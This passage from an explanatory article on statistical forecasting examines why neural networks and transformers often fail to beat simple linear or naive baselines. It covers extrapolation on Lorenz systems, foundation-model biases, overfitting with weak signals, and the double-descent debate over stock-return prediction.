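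| Network, same months, 4 hidden units | 21 | 1.91 | 1.03 | 6.82 |
| Network, all of the last 13 months, 4 hidden units | 61 | 0.26 | 1.12 | 4.12 |
| Linear regression, 1, 12 and 13 months back | 4 | 1.18 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Airline model | 2 | 1.08 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Going from two to four hidden units improved the fit slightly but made the whole-year error twenty times as large. Faraway and Chatfield plotted both networks' forecasts against the recent level of the series and found that the larger network's curve fit the middle of the data, where most points lay, in a way that made its forecasts too low at high values. One month ahead, its error was only about 3.5 times that of the smaller network, so recursion, which feeds forecasts back in as inputs, made the errors at high values much larger.

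Transforming the series did not fix the networks' forecasts. A network trained on the logged series with both kinds of differencing had a whole-year error of 4.35, compared with 2.16 for a naive forecast from the same differences. Faraway and Chatfield noted that the logarithms had left little nonlinearity for a network to learn. They also found that no month exceeded the same month a year earlier by more than 40%, so a network given that earlier month could approximate the growth without logarithms. When they forecast the last 18 months instead of 12, the best network had an error of 1.33, compared with 0.61 for the airline model.

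A network can now learn patterns from other series before it forecasts this one. Cherif (2026), in *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, tested Chronos-Bolt, an Amazon network pretrained on many other series, on the same airline data. Its scaled error was 0.688, almost the same as the 0.685 of exponential smoothing, a classical method that updates a level, trend and seasonal pattern. Repeating last year's value had a scaled error of 1.313.

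### Two simplified weather systems

In a real series, we can rarely tell whether a forecast failed because the inputs were new or because the rule had changed. *Generalization properties of feed-forward neural networks trained on Lorenz systems* (Scher and Messori, 2019) separates the two causes by using simulated systems whose equations stay the same everywhere. The first system, Lorenz63, is a crude three-variable model of the atmosphere. Its path traces two loops that look like a butterfly's wings.

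A ReLU network trained on the whole butterfly forecast the next time step with an error usually below 0.03. When it was trained on only one wing, its error on the other was about 0.7, too large for the forecasts to be useful. The forecasts moved back towards the wing in the training data, and repeated forecasts reached it within a few steps. When Scher and Messori removed only the tip of a wing from the training data, the error there was about ten times the normal level, but the forecasts were still reasonable and repeated forecasts entered the missing tip.

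The network trained on both wings seems to have learned them separately. Scher and Messori found the 20 units in each of its layers whose output varied least within the left wing. Holding those outputs constant hardly affected forecasts on the left wing but sharply raised the error on the right. The same was true of nearly all of 20 network designs. Training the network to forecast the change from one step to the next, as in differencing, roughly halved the error on the missing wing, but repeated forecasts starting there drifted out of the training range altogether.

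The second system, Lorenz95, has 40 points around a circle, each of which affects its neighbours. The networks' errors in regions missing from training were no larger than elsewhere, and long runs of repeated forecasts did enter those regions. Scher and Messori found this surprising, because a system with 40 variables seems harder than one with three. The result may be partly due to a change of network. For Lorenz95 they used a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every point of the circle, so an unfamiliar overall state may consist of familiar local pieces. They also warn that it is hard to choose a meaningful region to remove when there are 40 variables.

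In another experiment, Scher and Messori slowly raised a number in the equations during training and gave the network its current value as an input, much like giving a network the date or the level of greenhouse gases. After training on a narrow range of that number, networks given its value forecast worse outside that range than networks that weren't. After training on a wider range, the extra input improved forecasts in Lorenz95 at middle and high values, but in Lorenz63 networks with it did at best about as well as networks without it.

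### Basic patterns and pretrained networks

Pretraining on many series greatly widens the range of patterns in the training data. Time series foundation models, large networks that forecast new series without retraining, might therefore be expected to continue simple patterns easily. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, tested this with SimpleTimeBench, a set of 28 artificial processes:

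| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trends | 4 | constant, straight line, staircase, exponential |
| Repeating waves | 6 | sine, square, sawtooth |
| Changing waves | 3 | waves that grow, fade or speed up |
| Independent noise | 9 | normal, uniform, Poisson |
| Linked random steps | 6 | random walk, sudden impulses |

Each process generated 1,024 series. Amazon's Chronos-2, Salesforce's Moirai and Datadog's Toto received 208 steps of each series and forecast the next 48. Chronos-2 was the best overall. Its error on straight lines was 1% of the error from always forecasting the historical mean, and on square and sawtooth waves it was 3% or 4%. On normal noise it matched the historical mean, which is the best possible forecast there. On waves that speed up, its error was 6% higher than the historical mean's.

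Chronos-2, Toto and Moirai all tended to make forecasts too close to the historical mean. Ghoroghchian and colleagues counted how often a forecast fell between that mean and the true value, which should happen half the time. On trends and waves, it happened 69% of the time for Chronos-2, 66% for Toto and 80% for Moirai. The count ignores the size of the error. It was 98% for Chronos-2 on straight lines, although those forecasts were almost exactly right.

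Chronos-2 showed a larger weakness on exponential growth, where the true series moved 1.90 times as far at each step as its forecast. (Ghoroghchian and colleagues report 1.88 for Toto and 2.20 for Moirai, but describe these as averages over all trends and waves.) Chronos-2's error was still only 37% of the error from repeating the last value, so it followed the growth but underestimated it.

Cherif found the same tendency in Chronos-Bolt by generating series with a known trend and comparing the slope of each forecast with the true slope. Chronos-Bolt's forecasts had 80% of the true slope on straight lines and 36% on exponentials, compared with 102% and 98% for exponential smoothing. On series with no trend, Chronos-Bolt had the lowest error because it didn't forecast one. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) likewise reports that Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, a Google model,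 tend to overestimate how persistent a series is.

SimpleTimeBench also tests whether models can use a second series. In one test, the second series was a copy of the target shifted 48 steps earlier, so it already contained the whole answer. Chronos-2 barely used it, and on random walks its error fell only from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error of repeating the last value. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues labelled the second series as known future values, Chronos-2 copied it almost perfectly. For Moirai, adding an unrelated second series raised the error ratio from 1.07 to 4.75.

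The same weakness appeared in real data. Flow at one gauge on the Delaware River lags flow at another gauge 100 miles upstream by about 14 hours. Adding the upstream readings cut the error of DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters, by 24%, but cut Chronos-2's error by only 6%. Chronos-2 had the lower error without those readings, and with them the two models had almost the same error.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues then retrained Chronos-2 on the artificial series to see which failures they could repair:

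- **Exponential series only:** three measures of error and damping improved by more than 50%. Rescaling the inputs therefore doesn't prevent a network from learning exponential growth, in line with the RevIN calculation above.
- **All four fixed trends:** the bias towards the mean on exponentials shrank by 26%, and the model remained accurate on the other three.
- **Noise and random steps with a shifted copy:** the typical error fell by about 24% relative to simple baselines. On random walks it was still 0.77 times that of repeating the last value, even though the inputs contained the answer. The error was still falling when training stopped.
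- **All 28 processes together:** the typical error fell by only 1.4% relative to simple baselines. The model improved on some processes at the expense of others and still made little use of the shifted copy.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect that the architecture cannot hold all these skills at once. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on exponentials, because they tried one training recipe and acknowledge that longer or different training might work better. The success with four trends together also shows that a model can learn exponentials without forgetting straight lines.

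## Why do weak signals and short records lead a network to fit noise?

In the airline test, the network with 61 weights had about an eighth of the training error of the network with 11 weights, but twelve times the error over the forecast year. Extrapolation may explain part of the failure, but a network with 61 weights and eleven years of monthly data can also fit random variation that won't recur. This problem is worse when the signal is weak, because fitting the noise can add more forecast error than learning the signal removes. A short record also makes it worse because the noise has fewer observations over which to average out.

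### How a lower training error can mean a worse forecast

Each outcome in the training data is the signal plus some noise, ε. Write a model's forecast as the signal plus a deviation, g. The model's error on one example is then ε − g, and its mean squared error on the training data is

average of ε² − 2 × average of εg + average of g²

If g happens to be positive where the noise was positive, and negative where it was negative, the middle term lowers the training error. On new data the noise is unrelated to g, so the middle term averages zero and the expected error is the noise variance plus the average of g². The coffee shop's eight examples, where the average of ε² is 27.5, show the effect:

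| Share of each random part that the model copies | Training error | Expected error on new data, same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Half | 6.9 | 34.4 |
| All | 0 | 55.0 |

A flexible model's fit moves down this table as training continues, unless something stops it. A straight line has only a slope and a constant, so it can't fit eight separate random deviations.

### How many observations does a weak signal need?

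For linear regression, a formula gives the average cost of fitting noise. Suppose that the true relation is linear, that the model has p inputs and n independent training examples, and that the noise has variance σ². If the inputs follow a normal distribution and n is greater than p + 1, the regression's expected error on new data is σ² plus

extra error = σ²p ÷ (n − p − 1)

Noise makes every estimated coefficient slightly wrong, and on average each of the p coefficients adds σ² ÷ (n − p − 1) to the squared error, a classical result that Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) prove in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*. This amount doesn't depend on the strength of the signal, so estimating a weak relation adds as much error as estimating a strong one.

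Suppose a series has a variance of 1 and ten inputs can explain 1% of it, so the signal variance is 0.01 and the noise variance is 0.99. If a linear regression estimates the ten coefficients from 600 monthly observations, estimation error adds 0.99 × 10 ÷ 589, or about 0.017, to its mean squared error on new data. Always forecasting the average misses the whole signal, but this adds only 0.01. The regression therefore does worse than the average, even though it has the right inputs and the relation never changes. Its R² is about −0.7% on new data but about 2.65% on the training data, because the ten coefficients also fit noise, which lowers the training error by 0.99 × 10 ÷ 600, or 0.0165.

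The regression breaks even when the extra error equals the signal variance, which happens at

n = p + 1 + p ÷ (signal-to-noise ratio)

Here that is about 1,000 months, or 83 years. If the same ten inputs explained half the variance, 21 months would be enough. With a true R² of 1%, the results are:

| Inputs | Months | Extra error | R² on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 0.091 | −8.1% |
| 10 | 600 | 0.017 | −0.7% |
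| 10 | 1,001 | 0.010 | 0% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 600 | 0.090 | −8.0% |
| 300 | 600 | 0.993 | −98% |

With half as many inputs as observations, the extra error is as large as the noise itself. (The formula does not cover models with more parameters than observations, which can behave quite differently.)

Normally distributed inputs give close to the smallest extra error. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proved that the worst-case extra error is at least σ²p ÷ (n − p + 1) for any input distribution, which in the 600-month example is almost the same as the error with normal inputs. In simulations by Sudjianto and Burakov, the formula for normal inputs understated the error when the inputs had frequent extreme values and the sample was small. Mourtada also proved that no method has a smaller worst-case error than least squares when the true coefficients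 could be anything. So a method that does better on weak signals must rely on an assumption, such as that the coefficients are small.

Even a linear forecasting model can have thousands of coefficients. If it predicts several series from the recent past of all of them, the number of coefficients is the square of the number of series times the length of the lookback window, so seven series and 96 past hours give 4,704. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, describe the usual remedies, which are to set most coefficients to zero, shrink them towards chosen values, or replace the many series with a few common factors.

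### Overlapping windows and effective sample size

The formula assumes independent examples, but windows cut from the same series are not independent. The most common long-range forecasting benchmarks come from the Electricity Transformer Temperature (ETT) collection, which records the oil temperature and electrical loads of power transformers. Its best-known dataset, ETTh1, has seven series of 17,420 hourly readings from July 2016 to July 2018 (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*). The standard split uses only the first 20 months: 12 for training, 4 for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training) and 4 for testing (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026, *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?*).

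With a lookback of 336 hours and a horizon of 96, one training year yields more than 8,000 windows, but at most 20 without overlap. With a lookback and horizon of 720 hours each, it yields more than 7,000 windows, but at most 6 without overlap. Because the number of windows depends so heavily on these lengths, *Predict Backbone, Graft Dynamics* (2026) reports the number of time points instead.

Overlapping training examples also repeat one-off readings. With a horizon of 96, a single odd reading is part of the correct answer in up to 96 examples and part of the input in up to 336 others. Each pass through the training data therefore pushes the network towards that reading dozens of times, as if the event had happened that often.

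The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. It depends on what the model has to estimate. If the correlation between two values shrinks by a factor ρ with each extra step between them, the effective sample size for estimating an average is

n × (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

With ρ = 0.95, a year of 8,760 hourly readings is equivalent to about 225 independent ones. Overlapping inputs do less harm when a model forecasts one step ahead, as in the coffee shop, because each example has a new outcome with its own noise. The problem is greatest for long horizons and slowly changing inputs. A record of 600 months contains 589 overlapping twelve-month periods to forecast but only 50 separate years. If the inputs barely change from month to month, the effective sample size is close to 50, and the formula gives an extra error of about a quarter of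 the noise variance for a model with ten inputs.

A record also contains more repetitions of some patterns than of others. The ETTh1 training year contains 365 daily cycles and 52 weekly ones, but only one yearly cycle. The test months fall roughly in the winter of 2017–18, and the training data contain only one earlier winter. No model can work out from that winter alone which features are typical of winters in general.

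Many forecasters apply one shared model to every series, which multiplies the number of training examples by seven on ETTh1. But the seven readings come from the same equipment over the same months, so they reflect much of the same weather and many of the same chance events. The test scores are uncertain because independent data are scarce there too. At a horizon of 720 hours, the four test months contain only four separate 30-day periods. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, ask what has improved when a new model lowers the error by 0.003. On ETTh1, a difference that small could easily be chance.

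### The order of learning

Stopping training early can reduce how much noise a network fits, because networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise the noise in individual ones. Linear regression shows why. If the coefficients start at zero and gradient descent lowers the squared error with a fixed learning rate, the model learns fastest along the combinations of inputs that vary most.

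In the example with ten inputs and 600 months, suppose that every pair of inputs has a correlation of 4/9, as economic indicators that partly move together might. Their common movement then has a variance of 5, and each of the nine other independent combinations has a variance of 5/9. With a step size of 0.1, each step closes half of the remaining gap to the final fit for the common movement but only 5.6% of it for each other combination. After five steps, the model has learned 97% of what it will learn about the common movement and 25% of what it will learn about the other combinations.

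If the model has learned a share s of a combination, that combination adds

(1 − s)² × its signal variance + s² × σ² ÷ n

to the error. The left-hand term is signal that the model still misses, and the right-hand term is noise that it has already fitted. Adding up all ten combinations gives:

| Where the signal lies | Before training | After 5 steps | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the common movement | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.0165 |
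| In one other combination | 0.0100 | 0.0081 | 0.0165 |

The last column is slightly below the earlier 0.017 because this calculation treats the inputs as fixed. Early stopping helps a great deal when the signal is in the common movement, and much less otherwise.

The order of learning depends on how much the inputs vary, so training does not separate signal from noise. The model learns any noise that lines up with the common movement as quickly as it learns the signal. In the top row, more than half of the remaining 0.0025 is noise of this kind. Infinitely wide networks in the idealised regime that Xu and colleagues studied follow the same rule, because their training is equivalent to a linear method with a very large set of inputs. Ordinary networks may not follow it.

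The idea that networks learn structure first and noise later fits classification better than forecasting. When a few photographs in a large collection are mislabeled, most labels are still correct, and the wrong ones contradict the labels of many similar photographs. In forecasting, every outcome contains noise. With an R² of 1%, the noise variance is 99 times the signal variance, so there may be no early stage in which a network learns mainly signal.

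Forecasting networks often get worse with further training, as iTransformer did on ETTh1 after its third pass, but this decline alone doesn't identify the cause. In *UrbanAI 2025 Challenge* (2025), a transformer that forecast temperature from other variables had an error of 0.033 in training, 0.530 in validation and 1.437 in testing. NLinear, a linear model, had a test error of 0.522. Fitting noise could explain the transformer's rise in error from training to validation. But it should raise validation and test errors by similar amounts, so the much higher test error suggests that the test period also differed from the validation period.

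### Transformers against a single linear layer

In 2022, Zeng and colleagues tested whether the extra flexibility of transformers improved forecasts. A transformer computes a weighted combination of past values and recalculates the weights for every window, a mechanism called attention. Zeng and colleagues compared five transformers with one-layer models that forecast each future value as a weighted sum of the values in the lookback window. Their best-known model, DLinear, splits the window into a moving average and a remainder and applies separate weights to each. NLinear subtracts the window's last value from every value in the window, then adds it back to the forecast.

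The mean squared errors at a horizon of 96 steps, on series rescaled to a common size, included these:

| Dataset | DLinear | FEDformer | Informer | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.140 | 0.193 | 0.274 | 1.588 |
| Road traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 0.719 | 2.723 |
| Exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.847 | 0.081 |
| ETTh1 | 0.375 | 0.376 | 0.865 | 1.295 |

Across nine datasets, the best linear model usually had 20% to 50% less error than FEDformer, the strongest transformer overall. On exchange rates, repeating the last observed value beat every transformer. Zeng and colleagues suggested that the transformers had fitted sudden random changes in the training data.

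Zeng and colleagues gave the linear models 336 past steps and the transformers 96 to show each type at its best, because linear models fit poorly with short inputs and transformers overfitted with long ones. When a plain linear model also received 96 steps, FEDformer beat it on ETTh1 at all four horizons, with an error of 0.376 against 0.400 at the shortest. The linear model still had a much lower error on exchange rates.

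In another test, Zeng and colleagues varied the lookback window from 24 to 720 steps on the traffic and electricity data. The linear models' errors fell sharply as the window grew, while the transformers' errors stayed level or rose. The researchers concluded that transformers given longer sequences "tend to overfit temporal noises".

That explanation is plausible, since a longer window gives a flexible model more accidental matches to find, but the experiment measured only test errors. Two other results from Zeng and colleagues complicate it. First, training on one year of traffic data instead of the full training set lowered FEDformer's error at every horizon, for example from 0.587 to 0.568, whereas a model fitting noise should improve with more data. The extra data may have differed from the test period, or, as they suggest, a complete year may show the patterns more clearly. Second,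 randomly shuffling the values in each window barely changed the transformers' errors on exchange rates but raised the linear model's by 27%. The transformers evidently made little use of the order of the values, which is a failure to find signal.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, offer an explanation for transformers' poor forecasts that doesn't involve fitting noise. For series in which each value is a fixed weighted sum of the last few values plus noise, they proved that a one-layer transformer with simplified attention has a higher expected error than linear regression, even when the transformer has the best possible weights. The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of past values n grows. The proof covers only series for which a linear rule is the best forecast, so it doesn't show that transformers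 do worse on series with more complicated patterns.

### What later comparisons found

Newer transformers cope better with long windows. PatchTST groups neighbouring values into segments before applying attention, and iTransformer applies attention across series instead of across time. Ait Yahia and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which every model received 720 past steps. TimeBase is a linear model with fewer than 400 parameters, while the two transformers have more than a million. The errors are averages over four horizons:

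| Model | ETTh1 | Electricity use | Road traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeBase | 0.404 | 0.167 | 0.418 |
| PatchTST | 0.420 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| iTransformer | 0.453 | 0.165 | 0.406 |

The transformers won on road traffic, which has 862 series with strong daily and weekly cycles, and lost on ETTh1, which has seven series, as we would expect if flexibility helps only when there is enough signal and data.

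The best window length still varies. In *FreqLite* (2026), a small PatchTST had the lowest average error with 96-step windows (0.354, against 0.399 for DLinear), but a small linear model beat it with long windows. *RI-Loss* (2025) reports that DLinear and iTransformer gained the most from longer windows, but that the gains have a limit because old values can mislead a model after the series has changed.

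Ait Yahia and colleagues also measured how many parameters the benchmarks need. They fitted linear models exactly, without training a network, to forecast 720 hours from the previous 720. An unrestricted model needs 518,400 weights. A restricted one forecasts each hour of the day only from the same hour on the previous 30 days, and it uses the same 900 weights (30 × 30) for all 24 hours. On ETTh1 the restricted model had an error of 0.426, compared with 0.434 for the unrestricted model and 0.655 for repeating the last day. The restricted model therefore learned something, and the other 517,500 weights did not reduce the error. But the restriction is an assumption about the data, and it can be wrong. On ETTm2, a dataset with readings every 15 minutes, a similar restriction raised the error at a horizon of 96 steps from 0.162 to 0.198.

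Brigato, Morand and colleagues (*There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, 2025) trained more than 3,500 networks on 14 datasets, and no model was best throughout. Chen, Céspedes and Barnaghi (*A Closer Look at Transformers for Time Series Forecasting*, 2025) found that simpler transformers consistently did better than elaborate ones. They attribute this largely to the benchmarks, whose series are fairly stationary and depend mostly on their own past. Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (*Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, 2026) argue that researchers comparing models often credit an architecture with gains that come from other design choices.

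Exchange rates remain the clearest case of a weak signal. In 2026 tests by Ait Yahia and colleagues, repeating the last value still beat every linear model they fitted, with an error of 0.081 against 0.084 at a horizon of 96 days and 0.810 against 0.916 at 720. The usual remedy for fitting noise is to restrict the coefficients more strongly. When they widened the range of restrictions to choose from, stronger ones did better on the validation data, but the test error at 720 days rose to 1.10. They took this as a sign that the series had changed between the validation and test periods.

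## Can a model with more parameters than observations still forecast well?

Many neural networks have far more parameters than training examples, fit those examples exactly, and still do well on new data. Linear regression can behave the same way. In a regression on 600 months of data, each extra input adds error at first, and with 590 inputs the added error is about 66 times the noise variance. This is why time series textbooks tell forecasters to use as few parameters as possible. Once the inputs outnumber the observations, however, the error starts to fall again.

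### Why the error falls again

When a regression has more coefficients than observations, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Training that starts with all coefficients at zero also reaches this solution.

Suppose the only training example has an outcome of 6, all of it noise, and every input is randomly +1 or −1. With P inputs, the minimum-norm solution gives each coefficient a size of 6/P and fits the 6 exactly. On a new example the inputs have new random signs, so most contributions cancel and the forecast has a typical size of 6/√P.

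| Inputs | Size of each coefficient | Training error | Typical size of a new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0 | 0.06 |

The large model has memorised the noise, but it spreads the noise so thinly that other forecasts hardly change. It would spread a signal just as thinly, so the signal would hardly change other forecasts either.

The complexity ratio c is the number of parameters divided by the number of training observations. For independent inputs of equal variance, noise variance σ² and signal variance S, a formula from Coqueret and Laguerre (which also covers relations that change) gives the extra error in large samples:

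- c below 1: σ² × c ÷ (1 − c)
- c above 1: σ² ÷ (c − 1) + S × (1 − 1/c)

At c = 1 only one set of coefficients fits the data exactly, and it usually contains huge values, so the error becomes very large. As c rises above 1, the fitted noise shrinks, while the missed signal, S × (1 − 1/c), grows. In many problems the error also falls at first, as a very small model gains inputs it needs. The error then falls, rises and falls again as c increases, a pattern statisticians call double descent. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) credits Belkin and colleagues with documenting it in 2019. Benign overfitting is the related finding that a model can fit its training data exactly, noise included, and still forecast well.

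### Falling error without any signal

With a weak signal, the second descent can be misleading. Take a series with a variance of 1, of which the inputs can explain 1%:

| c | Fitted noise | Missed signal | R² on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.990 | 0 | −98% |
| 1.1 | 9.900 | 0.001 | −989% |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.005 | −98.5% |
| 10 | 0.110 | 0.009 | −10.9% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | −1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.010 | −0.1% |

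From c = 1.1 to c = 1,000, R² improves greatly but stays below zero. The largest model does best because its forecasts barely differ from the average. Under these assumptions, a minimum-norm model beats the average only if the signal-to-noise ratio is above c ÷ (c − 1), which is always more than 1. Benign overfitting is much easier when a few strongly varying combinations of inputs carry the signal and many weak ones absorb the noise. Even then, falling error doesn't show that the model has found signal. Guo and colleagues point out that double descent appears even when there is no signal, because the fitted noise alone produces the peak and the fall in error.

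Ridge regression reduces the peak. It minimises the training error plus a penalty z times the sum of squared coefficients, so a larger z pulls the forecasts closer to the average. With inputs of equal variance, the best z is c divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. For c = 10, the best z is 10 if the inputs can explain half the variance of the target and 990 if they can explain 1%. With no signal, the best z is infinite, and Guo and colleagues prove that the ridge model then becomes the historical average.

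The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of how flexible a penalised model is. A better one is the effective degrees of freedom, which measures how strongly the fitted values respond to the training outcomes:

1 + the sum over all independent combinations of inputs of d² ÷ (d² + z)

Here d² is the variance of a combination, and the 1 stands for the constant. In the early-stopping example, one combination had a variance of 5 and nine had 5/9. Without a penalty, the ten combinations and the constant each count fully, so the model has 11 degrees of freedom. With z = 1 it has 1 + 0.83 + 9 × 0.36, or about 5. A model with 12,000 inputs and 12 observations can have at most 12, whatever the penalty, because it is fitted to only 12 outcomes.

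### Twelve thousand features and twelve months of returns

Stock returns have one of the weakest signals in forecasting, and researchers have argued over double descent more for returns than for any other forecasting problem. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, forecast the monthly return of the US stock market from 1926 to 2020. They started with 15 standard predictors, including the dividend yield, the Treasury bill rate, inflation and the previous month's return.

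They used random Fourier features to vary the model's size without adding information. Each pair of features is the sine and cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the 15 predictors. This gives a two-layer neural network with fixed random weights in the first layer, so training fits only the second layer, by ridge regression. They created up to 12,000 features and trained on the most recent 12, 60 or 120 months. With 12 months, c reached 1,000. They repeated this for 1,000 random draws of the weights and averaged the results.

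They judged the forecasts mainly by the profits of a strategy that each month invests an amount proportional to the forecast. The strategy's Sharpe ratio is its average return above the return on cash, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Its information ratio is the same calculation for the part of the return that holding the market does not explain. If every forecast has the right sign but is ten times too large, the strategy makes money even though R² is terrible.

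Kelly and colleagues found the pattern that double descent predicts. The strategy's volatility exploded near c = 1 and then fell, and the Sharpe ratio generally rose with complexity. For 12-month windows they reported:

| Model | Penalty z | R² | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio | Worst month, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 predictors, linear | almost none | −9,764% | −0.11 | −0.16 | −98.5 |
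| 15 predictors, linear | 1,000 | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 | −2.4 |
| 12,000 features | 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 | −1.2 |

They also proved that R² and the Sharpe ratio both rise steadily as such a model includes more features. The theorem assumes that the true signal is spread evenly over a very large number of features, that those missing from the model have little correlation with those in it, and that the penalty is the best possible. Kelly (2025), in the lecture slides *The Virtue of Complexity*, concludes that forecasters should use the largest model they can compute, and reports the same pattern for bonds, commodities and currencies.

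The table gives weaker support to that advice than the theorem does. A penalty alone raised the linear model's Sharpe ratio from −0.11 to 0.46, and the 12,000 features added only 0.01. With 120-month windows the penalised linear model did better, at 0.49 against 0.41. The large model did have smaller losses, and it earned a return that the linear model could not explain, with a t-statistic of 2.5. (A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 count as significant by convention.)

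### What the forecast consists of

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, asked how a model could learn anything from 12 months of very noisy returns. When the features outnumber the observations, the minimum-norm forecast is a weighted average of the 12 training returns, with larger weights on months whose predictors resemble today's. With thousands of random Fourier features, the similarity of two months is close to exp(−2D), where D is the sum of squared differences between their 15 predictors. If D is 0.1, the similarity is 0.82, and if D is 1, it is 0.14.

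Most of the predictors, such as the dividend yield, change slowly, so the months most like the current one are nearly always the latest, and the model gives their returns the most weight. This makes it a momentum strategy, which buys more after the market has risen. When the predictors are volatile, all the distances grow, the weights shrink and the strategy invests less. Kelly and colleagues reported that their model learned to sell before 14 of 15 recessions. Nagel attributes this to the volatility of the predictors, which reduces the strategy's investment whether or not it has learned anything about recessions.

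Nagel built the simple strategy directly by weighting the last 12 returns by 12/78, 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, then dividing the total by the recent variance of the predictors. Two experiments then tested whether the large model learns from the data. One altered the returns so that rises tended to reverse, so a model that learns should bet against recent returns. The other rebuilt each predictor after randomly flipping the signs of its monthly shocks, which removed most of the predictors' information about returns but kept their slow movement and pattern of volatility.

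| Strategy | Information ratio | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 features | 0.255 | 2.4 |
| Simple rule | 0.388 | 3.7 |
| 12,000 features, after allowing for the simple rule | 0.100 | 0.9 |
| 12,000 features, returns that reverse | −0.193 | −1.8 |
| 12,000 features, predictors with flipped signs | 0.228 | 2.2 |

The large model kept following the trend even when doing so lost money, and it kept almost all its profit when its predictors had lost most of their information. Neither result is conclusive, because the loss on reversing returns falls just short of conventional significance, and Nagel accepts that a nonlinear model could in principle find a real link between the volatility of the predictors and later returns. But the algebra alone explains both results. The theory of Kelly and colleagues also predicts a much smaller profit than they found. Their calibration gives a Sharpe ratio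 of about 0.05, or about 0.17 a year if that is a monthly figure, compared with the 0.47 they found. Nagel adds that almost all the gains came before the 1970s.

### The missing constant

Kelly and colleagues ran their regressions without a constant. The stock market rises on average, so a model without a constant that learns nothing from its inputs forecasts zero instead of the average return. Guo and colleagues report that Buncic (2025) added a constant and combined the forecasts from different random draws before measuring performance, and that the advantage of complexity then disappeared. According to Coqueret and Laguerre, performance fell as complexity rose, and small models had much higher Sharpe ratios than the large ones in the original study.

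Without a constant, a model can still build one from its features. Over 12 months, the sine or cosine of a slowly changing predictor is almost a fixed number, so it can do the job of the missing constant. Guo and colleagues tested this by subtracting each feature's average over the training window. They then compared Sharpe ratios for 1931–2020, using 12,000 features and 12-month windows:

| Penalty z | With a constant | No constant, as in the original | No constant, averages subtracted |
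|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Chosen from the training window | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

A strategy that invests in proportion to the average of the last 12 returns had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43, compared with 0.51 for holding the market. With averages subtracted and no constant, the large models could no longer recreate the average return, and most of their profit vanished. With a constant, they did about as well as the 12-month average. Their squared error was no better than that average's, with a relative R² of −1% without a penalty and zero with a penalty of 1,000. Elmore and Strauss (2025) also found a 97.5% correlation between the 12-month average and the forecasts of a heavily penalised model.

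The penalties support the same conclusion. When Guo and colleagues chose the penalty z afresh each month from past data, the procedure picked the largest value available, one billion, in 48% of months. The typical model had 2.5 effective degrees of freedom, including one for the constant. In another test, they replaced the features 100 times with blocks from other periods chosen at random. Two thirds of these versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the original.

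This evidence doesn't prove that stock returns contain no signal. The theorem about infinite penalties describes what happens if there is none, but a signal too weak to detect in 90 years of returns would give much the same results. Over 90 years, the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is about 0.1. With 120-month windows and a small penalty, the features added a significant profit over the full period, but the profit wasn't significant in either half of the sample or when the penalty was chosen from past data. The 12-month average isn't a reliable forecast either. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.52 before 1975, against 0.46 for the market, and 0.35 afterwards, against 0.56 for the market.

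### Noisy predictors and small samples

Cartea, Jin and Shi (2025) object that Kelly and colleagues underestimate noise in the predictors. As Coqueret and Laguerre explain it, each additional predictor can add measurement error as well as information, so a bigger model may learn from worse data. Random Fourier features do not avoid this problem, because an error in one of the 15 original predictors enters all 12,000 features.

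Fallahgoul (2025), in *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance*, derived bounds on how many observations such models need to learn reliably. Nagel interprets these bounds as ruling out learning complex relations from samples as small as those Kelly and colleagues used. Fallahgoul also shows that rescaling the features within each training window, as Kelly and colleagues did, changes the model's measure of similarity. Nagel made a small adjustment for this and still reproduced the forecasts closely, with a correlation of 0.93.

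### The defence

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply that the criticisms have little bearing on the theory or the findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, which is the number of parameters, from effective complexity, which also depends on shrinkage. They also examine how large models learn from small samples and what limits that learning.

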